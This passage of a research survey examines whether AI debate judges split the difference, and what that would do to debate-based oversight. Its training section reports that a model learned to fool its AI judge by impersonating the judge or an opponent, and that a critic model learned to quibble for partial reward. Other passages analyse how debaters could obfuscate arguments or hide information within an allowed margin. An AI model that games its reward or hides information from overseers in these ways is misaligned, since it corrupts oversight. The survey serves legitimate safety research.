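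In one dispute, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, because caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody when he ended his story by asking whether he had done anything wrong, but all three blamed him when he instead said he didn't think he had.

Most of the changes went towards blaming the other party, which was already the most common verdict. If these models strongly favoured shared blame, we would expect doubtful cases to move towards that instead. Retelling the story in the third person was an exception, since it made both shared verdicts more frequent.

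The models also gave more shared verdicts when they had to explain their reasoning first (20.5%) than when they gave the verdict first (15.2%). Van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose these cases to include equal numbers of each verdict from GPT-4.1, so the percentages don't show how often models would share the blame in ordinary use. The reported percentages for shared and one-sided verdicts also leave about 13% of the answers unaccounted for. Still, designers often ask debate judges to reason first, and they should check whether this produces more split verdicts.

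### One model with two opposed roles

A disagreement can also occur within a single model's answer. Lee and colleagues studied this in *Silent Arbitration*, the experiment mentioned earlier, in which five small to mid-size models each played two opposed roles at once, such as buyer and seller, with neither role given priority. Each of the eight pairs of roles had 20 tasks, 10 favouring each role.

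The models followed only one of the roles in 45% of their answers, even though the prompt gave no reason to prefer either role. They compromised in 30%, answered separately for each role in 23%, and refused in 2%.

Since 35% of the compromises leaned towards one role, only about a fifth of all the answers were compromises with no lean.

The lean also did not show in the overall totals. Across all eight pairs, the one-sided answers divided almost evenly between the first role and the second, 52% to 48%. But in the buyer and seller tasks, 48% of all answers took the buyer's side and only 14% took the seller's.

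The models also usually didn't state the conflict outright. When Lee and colleagues asked directly whether the two roles were compatible, the models said no in 72% of cases. While doing the tasks, they said the roles were incompatible in only 22% of answers. Another 36% hinted at some tension, and 42% didn't mention it.

The wording of the prompt changed how balanced an answer looked much more than it changed the answer's lean. The models more often answered for each role separately when the prompt addressed the two roles one after the other, and more often took a side when it merged them into one list of traits. An AI judge's verdict may likewise look balanced because the prompt asked the judge to discuss both advocates. To find a hidden lean, an experimenter has to measure where the verdicts fall on a scale and compare them separately for each type of dispute.

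### Equal shares in a negotiation

An equal division is the simplest compromise, and AI negotiators sometimes choose it. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of models divide resources such as wood and stone. Each model had projects that the other couldn't see, and each project needed a particular mix of resources. The models exchanged up to five messages each and then decided separately what to take. If they took more in total than was available, neither earned anything.

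Pairs of models took equal amounts of a shared resource in 12.5% of 2,880 rounds. In 48.8% of those rounds, they missed the best possible joint result. Yao and colleagues interpret these cases as a shortcut in which the models settle for a division that looks fair instead of finding out what each of them needs.

The equal splits may have done little harm, though. Pairs missed the best result in about 48% of all rounds, so they did no worse when they split equally. An equal split was also sometimes part of the best solution.

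Yao and colleagues then let one pair of models see each other's projects from the start. Equal splits with a poor result fell from 5.0% of rounds to 1.7%. This suggests the models split things equally partly because they didn't know enough to do better. A debate judge also knows less than the two sides, but good advocates should tell it what it needs to know.

### How an independent judge differs

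The main difference is that a debate judge doesn't need anyone to agree with it, so a judge told only to find the right answer has less reason to compromise. A team member who wants the discussion to end has a reason to concede, as does a negotiator who will earn nothing if the two sides take too much. Sachdeva and van Nuenen normally instructed their models to put the correct verdict first. When a new prompt made agreement equally important, every model changed its verdict more often.

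Team members also start with their own opinions to defend, whereas a judge can start with none. If a judge does split the difference, a teammate's refusal to change position can't be the reason.

But the judge may be the same kind of model as the team members. Pappu and colleagues suspect that models compromise because developers train them to be agreeable. If so, this training would affect a judge too. They haven't tested this, which would require comparing versions of a model with and without the training.

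A developer can also bring the problem back by replacing one judge with several. If two judges give an answer 1 and a third gives it 0, their average is 0.67, a middle score that none of them chose. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of AI legal advice, avoids this by using the median, which is 1 in this case and follows the majority. Nor does a large panel guarantee independent opinions. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. By the standard formula for correlated measurements, such a panel is worth only

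10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

independent judges.

To test how much of the compromise comes from having to agree, an experimenter could give the transcripts of the moon exercise to a model that took no part, tell it who the expert was, and ask for its own ranking. If its ranking was close to the expert's and the team's was not, the cause would be the team's need to agree or its members' attachment to their first opinions. If it also ranked the heating unit eighth, an independent judge would be prone to the same compromise.

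## What a pull towards the middle would do to debate as AI oversight

Most debate experiments use questions with a known right answer, so the experimenters can count the judge's mistakes and compare its confidence with its accuracy. These experiments show little sign of a general pull towards the middle, and the judges were more often overconfident than underconfident. A pull could still appear in closer debates, and simple arithmetic is enough to predict its effect on training. The damage would depend mostly on how the developer turns the judge's verdict into a reward.

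### Judges in debates with a known answer

In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, people judged debates about stories they had not read and gave a probability for each answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 68 people judged claims about Covid-19. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptical. After two copies of GPT-4o had argued for three rounds, the judges called the claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used claims about little-known technologies, such as the 3D printing of organs. The judges, who were people or AI models, picked one of two statements and rated their confidence in the same way.

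| Judges and subject | Advocates | Right after debate | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, stories | People | 84% | 74% |
| People, stories | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |
| People, Covid-19 | GPT-4o | 70% | 60% |
| People, technologies | Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, technologies | Claude Opus 4.5 | 79% | 77% |

Reading the debates did not improve Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy, which was 85% beforehand. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after it read the same debates.

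A pull towards the middle should make judges less confident than they are accurate. The people who judged GPT-4's debates were right 78% of the time, yet they averaged −1.20 under a logarithmic scoring rule that gives −1 to a judge who says 50% at the start and stops. The penalty for extra rounds accounts for less than 0.2 of that score. Judges who gave their chosen answer 78% every time would have averaged −0.76 before the penalty, so only confident mistakes can explain such a low average.

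The Covid-19 judges were overconfident too, especially when their stated confidence was above 80%. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies (lower is better). Saying 50% every time scores 0.25, and saying 70% every time would have scored 0.21 in the debates. These judges would have scored better with more moderate confidence levels.

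Carro and colleagues recorded confidence both before and after the debate, which comes closer to a test. People's average confidence rose from 58 to 68 after they read both sides, while Claude Sonnet 4's went from 86 to 85. (A 50 on this scale isn't quite a probability of 50%, because 0 means "not at all confident".) In another condition, the researchers first gave Claude a true or a false general belief about the technology, and its confidence fell from 85 to 81 after the debate. It fell further, to 79, after a consultancy, where Claude heard only one side, so a pull towards the middle may not explain the drop. Even at 81, Claude was far too confident, because it was right in only 51% of those debates.

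None of these experiments varied the strength of the two cases in a controlled way, so they can't rule out a pull towards the middle when both cases are strong.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes a weakness that might produce a pull towards the middle. A strong model attempted a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge labelled it correct or incorrect. Debate improved the judge's labels in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives correct and incorrect solutions equal weight. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong solutions. Debate made no difference in the other two pairings.

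The researchers then reviewed samples of the judges' reasoning to see whether the judges had checked the claims or merely summarised them. In the three successful pairings, the judges checked claims in at least 91% of the debates they decided correctly. Among the cases it decided correctly, gpt-oss-20B checked claims in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and Qwen3-4B did so in 67% and 53%. A judge that only summarises two opposing speeches has little basis for choosing between them, so it may well split the difference if the format allows it, which this one did not.

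### A model of the pull

The model in this section is an illustration, not a published result. Let *p* be the probability that side A is right, given everything said in the debate. A judge with compromise bias reports

*q* = ½ + λ(*p* − ½).

The judge reports *p* unchanged if λ = 1 and always reports 50% if λ = 0. With λ = 0.4, a judge that should report 80% reports 62%. This is the wage model with λ in place of 1 − *w* and the midpoint fixed at ½.

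Suppose that A's reward is *q* and B's is 1 − *q*. A can make a strong argument, which justifies a probability of 80%, or a weaker one, which justifies 70%. An unbiased judge gives A 0.80 for the strong argument and 0.70 for the weaker one. The biased judge gives 0.62 and 0.58. A's best strategy is still the strong argument, but the difference in reward shrinks from 0.10 to 0.04.

Training has to detect that difference despite random variation in the judge's reports. If the reports have a standard deviation of *s*, the difference between the two averages will equal two standard errors after

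*n* = 8*s*² / (difference in reward)²

judgments of each argument. With *s* = 0.2, that is 32 judgments for the unbiased judge and 200 for the biased one, or about 6 times as many. In general, the number grows by a factor of 1/λ². Bazerman and Farber's main estimate for wage arbitrators (*w* = 0.36) would mean 2.4 times as many judgments, and Bloom's (*w* = 0.88) about 70 times as many. Neither figure is an estimate for AI judges.

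This assumes that the pull doesn't reduce the noise. If the judge forms a noisy opinion and then moves it towards 50%, the noise shrinks along with the signal, and the developer can undo the damage by scaling up the rewards. The loss remains when the noise comes in after the pull. For example, a judge that names A with probability *q* and B otherwise needs about 8 times as many verdicts to distinguish the two arguments when λ = 0.4.

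Without noise, the pull doesn't change the verdict of a judge that always names the likelier side, because *q* is above 50% exactly when *p* is. With noise, it can. If random variation with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points is added to *q* before the judge chooses, a judge that should be 80% sure of A names A 93% of the time without the pull and 73% with it.

A pull towards the middle also makes fixed penalties matter more. Suppose A could add a point that raises the justified probability from 70% to 75%, but the extra words would add a length penalty of 0.03. With an unbiased judge, A gains 0.05, which is more than the penalty. With λ = 0.4, A gains only 0.02, so it leaves out a point that would have helped the judge. Multiplying the total reward would increase the penalty too, so the developer has to reduce the penalty itself.

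The form of the reward matters as well. Michael and colleagues scored each debater by the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to its answer, which punishes a collapse severely. Say an honest argument justifies 60%, while a lie justifies 90% if it succeeds and 1% if the opponent exposes it. Under this reward, the lie pays only if the risk of exposure is below 9%. With λ = 0.4 the judge never goes below 30% for either side, and the lie pays at any risk below 26%. (If the reward is *q* itself, the pull doesn't change which gambles pay.)

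The result that the better argument still earns more also depends on λ being the same in every debate. If a judge moves towards the middle when it is confused, the debaters can influence λ. A debater whose case justifies only 20% earns 0.20 from a judge that follows the argument, but 0.38 if it can confuse the judge enough to lower λ to 0.4. The losing side then has a reason to make the debate hard to follow, for example by using the obfuscated arguments that Buhl and colleagues worry about.

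### When the advocates choose the numbers

The advocates' positions in these debates were fixed in advance. But in a debate about a quantity, each advocate can choose its own figure. Depending on what the advocates are trying to win, a judge who leans towards the midpoint may then reward exaggeration, as in wage arbitration.

Suppose the evidence shows that a data leak affected 600 customers. Alice says 1,000 and Bob says 500, so the midpoint is 750. A judge that puts a weight of 0.6 on the midpoint and 0.4 on the evidence answers 690. If the developer rewards Alice for a high answer and Bob for a low one, Alice has an incentive to exaggerate. She can raise the answer to 810 by claiming 1,400.

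Suppose the developer instead rewards whichever advocate is closer to the judge's answer. When the answer is 690, Alice is off by 310 and Bob by 190, so Bob wins by 120. An unbiased judge would answer 600, and Bob would win by 300. The biased judge shrinks the margin to 0.4 of that size, just as with fixed sides, but the more accurate advocate still wins. Alice would lose by more if she claimed 1,400. If both advocates say 600, neither can gain by changing their claim. The incentive to be accurate disappears when the judge takes the exact midpoint, because any two claims are then equally far from the answer.

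A drawback of rewarding closeness is that it teaches the advocates to predict the judge, including any other errors the judge makes consistently. The answer of 690 is also still wrong, which matters if the developer uses it for anything besides choosing a winner.

### Protocols that settle one small dispute

Some theorists have designed debates in which the judge never has to rule on the whole question. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses one such protocol, which Brown-Cohen and others published in 2024. It applies to a long chain of small steps, each with a result of 0 or 1. Some steps call for human judgement, so repeating one can change its result. One debater, A, claims that the chain probably ends in 1, and the other, B, denies it.

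1. At each step, A states the probability that the result is 1.
2. A and B each supply a random number, and the protocol combines the two so that neither side controls the draw. The step then becomes 1 with the probability A stated.
3. B either accepts A's figure or stops the debate to dispute it.
4. If B disputes the figure, the judge repeats that one step many times and compares the observed frequency with A's figure. B wins if they differ by at least a fixed margin. Otherwise A wins.
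5. If B never disputes a figure, the last step gives the verdict.

The margin is tiny and depends on how strongly an error in one step can affect the final result. Even in a mild case it is 1/600, or 0.17 percentage points, and with a margin that small the judge needs about 20 million repetitions. These constants are part of a mathematical proof and aren't meant for practical use.

The judge's estimate comes from the repetitions, so B can't move it by naming an extreme figure. A judge that compromised between the two debaters would remove this protection. Say A correctly states 90%, B insists on 50% for no good reason, and the judge skips the repetitions and settles on 70%. A's figure is 20 points from the ruling, so A loses, and B could win any debate by disputing a correct figure. Moving the ruling only 1% of the way from A's figure to B's would be enough to make A lose, since the ruling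 would be 89.6%, 0.4 points from A's figure. Calling a draw would be no better, because B would then earn half a win for every false challenge.

A wider margin would allow for a judge with a slight lean, but it would also give A more freedom. Holland and colleagues show that A can shade its figures within the margin without losing, and can thereby pass the judge information about something unrelated. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even though every figure is acceptable and the verdict is right.

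The protocol can't correct a bias in the repeated judgements, because it treats human judgement as the standard. If people lean towards the middle whenever they carry out a step, A wins by predicting the answer they would give with that bias.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, avoid probabilities altogether. Alice divides her claim into smaller claims and says which of them are true. In their example, the main claim holds if most of the published papers on a subject support it, and Alice says that two-thirds do. If the main claim is false, at most half of the papers support it, so she has misdescribed at least a sixth of them. That is a quarter of the papers she cited as support. Bob can pick one of those at random, with at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false claim, and the judge rules on that paper alone. (In a longer debate, Alice would divide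 that claim again.)

If Alice instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support her, one mistake would overturn her conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50. The rules let him point this out, and Alice then loses because her argument is too fragile. Under the theory's assumptions, playing honestly is each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does.

A ruling of "partly true" would leave this debate without a winner. Forcing the judge to choose doesn't fully solve the problem, because Bob needs several attempts to catch a dishonest Alice. After 16 independent attempts, she has only a 1% chance of escaping. But if an undecided judge sometimes guesses, and therefore rejects 5% of true claims, an honest Alice has a 56% chance of at least one false conviction over the same 16 attempts. The proof avoids this by assuming the judge gives one fixed answer to each question. In practice, the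 judge would have to rule several times on the same claim before convicting anyone.

### What debate training has shown

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant training experiment. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge's verdicts determine the reward. The Google DeepMind team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They used the known answers only to measure the results.

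In the ordinary version, the model plays Alice, who solves a problem, and the judge decides whether her final answer is right. In the debate version, the same model also plays Bob, who writes a short critique before the judge decides. The judge votes eight times independently and must choose Alice or Bob each time. If six votes go to Alice, she earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25.

Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, and by 60% of the way through training, almost all her solutions contained remarks in which she impersonated the judge or an opponent. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed much more reliable. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob, and didn't collapse afterwards. A model trained directly on the right answers reached 77.3%. The lasting accuracy matters more than the small gain at the peak, because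 a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

Early versions of the debate that allowed draws did no better than training without Bob, or did worse. Draws may have weakened the reward, as the λ model predicts. But Kenton and colleagues mention these trials only briefly, and other differences between the early and final versions could explain the result.

The final version had no draws, but averaging eight votes had a similar effect. Bob learned to quibble about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. These objections rarely won him a majority but sometimes got him part of the reward. One prompt told Bob to confirm correct solutions and warned him against misleading the judge, but he still ended up quibbling because every vote against Alice increased his reward.

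The judge's worst failure was favoring one side. Before the researchers limited the length of critiques, Bob wrote longer and longer ones and won on almost every problem. Limits of 50 to 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, stopped this but also kept Bob from fully explaining subtle errors. If the judge also tended to split the difference, the penalty would discourage long critiques even more strongly.

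In a further test, the researchers rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the truth, whether Alice was right or wrong. Bob improved slowly, although the same model could learn to tell right answers from wrong ones when they rewarded it directly for doing so. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge was too noisy or too stubborn. A small λ in the judge would also slow learning, so it would be worth checking the votes from this test for one.

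### Forcing a choice

The easiest remedy is to make the judge name a winner. Kenton and colleagues' main result shows that training can work with this format, though it doesn't show that the format was the reason. However, an undecided judge may choose based on speaking order, so the developer has to collect verdicts in both orders.

Averaging those verdicts makes the reward graded again, so Bob would again be rewarded for quibbles. The developer could reward him only for winning a majority, and he would get nothing for two votes out of eight. But he would also get nothing for three, so he couldn't tell from his reward that he was getting closer to a good objection. The developer would also need an odd number of votes to avoid ties.

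### Scoring the judge's probabilities

A developer who wants to keep the graded verdict can reward the judge for reporting its actual confidence. Michael and colleagues ranked their judges by average logarithmic score and showed them what they would score if either answer proved right. The average gap between confidence and accuracy in final verdicts was 11 points in debates between people and 17 points in consultancies with people. Every judge worked under the scoring rule, so the comparison shows a benefit of debate but doesn't test whether scoring helps.

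Scoring requires questions with known answers, and those may differ from the questions on which the developer needs help. The same is true of correcting the reports afterwards. If λ is known, the developer can recover the justified probability from

*p* = ½ + (*q* − ½)/λ,

which turns a report of 62% back into 80% when λ = 0.4. But the correction also multiplies any noise in the reports by 2.5, so training still needs the extra judgments. And if the judge hedges more on hard questions, a λ measured on easy ones will correct too little.

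### Requiring the judge to check claims

Requiring judges to check claims might help, but the evidence is only a correlation across five pairings. The judges that checked claims were the ones that benefited from debate, but they were also generally more capable and had critics that were better than they were at spotting wrong solutions. An instruction to check may not help a judge that lacks the ability to do so.

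Checking also takes computation, but the developer can save some by skipping the rebuttals. In the successful pairings, judges that saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as those that also saw the rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. One critique followed by a careful check may therefore be the better choice when the developer only needs a label. This may not hold for a weak judge in training. When Kenton and colleagues switched off their judge's reasoning and limited its replies to 50 words, letting Alice answer the critique made the verdicts more reliable.

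The judge should check a point it can settle, for example by running the program on an input that the critic says will break it. The result gives the judge a reason to reject one side, which a summary of the speeches can't provide.

### Using several judges

Carro and colleagues tested whether groups judge better than individuals. They sorted human judges who had read the same debate into groups of three and counted their votes. The majority was right 62.5% of the time, and 65.3% when they weighted each vote by the judge's confidence. Letting people discuss the debate before answering again did not improve their accuracy, but it raised their average confidence from 66 to 71.

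Groups of AI judges gained less from debate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 voted, their accuracy rose from 51% before the debate to 54% after it, which could be chance. When they had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Judges in the minority gave way in 54% of those discussions and judges in the majority in only 5%, so agreement came from conformity rather than compromise, though the judges had only two statements to choose from. Groups of seven did no better than groups of three, but discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in groups of seven that mixed different models and personas.

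A panel can't remove a bias its members share. If every judge has λ = 0.4, so does their average. A shared pull wouldn't distort confidence-weighted voting, because it would shrink all the weights equally. But if one judge hedges more than the others, this kind of voting would give it too little influence.

A panel can reduce noise, but only up to a limit. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.21 between AI judges' errors, and at that correlation a panel of any size reduces noise no more than about 4.8 (1/0.21) independent judges would. With a pull of λ = 0.4, the developer would need about 6 times as many independent judgments, so a larger panel on the same debates couldn't make up for the pull. The developer would need more debates, or judges that make different mistakes.
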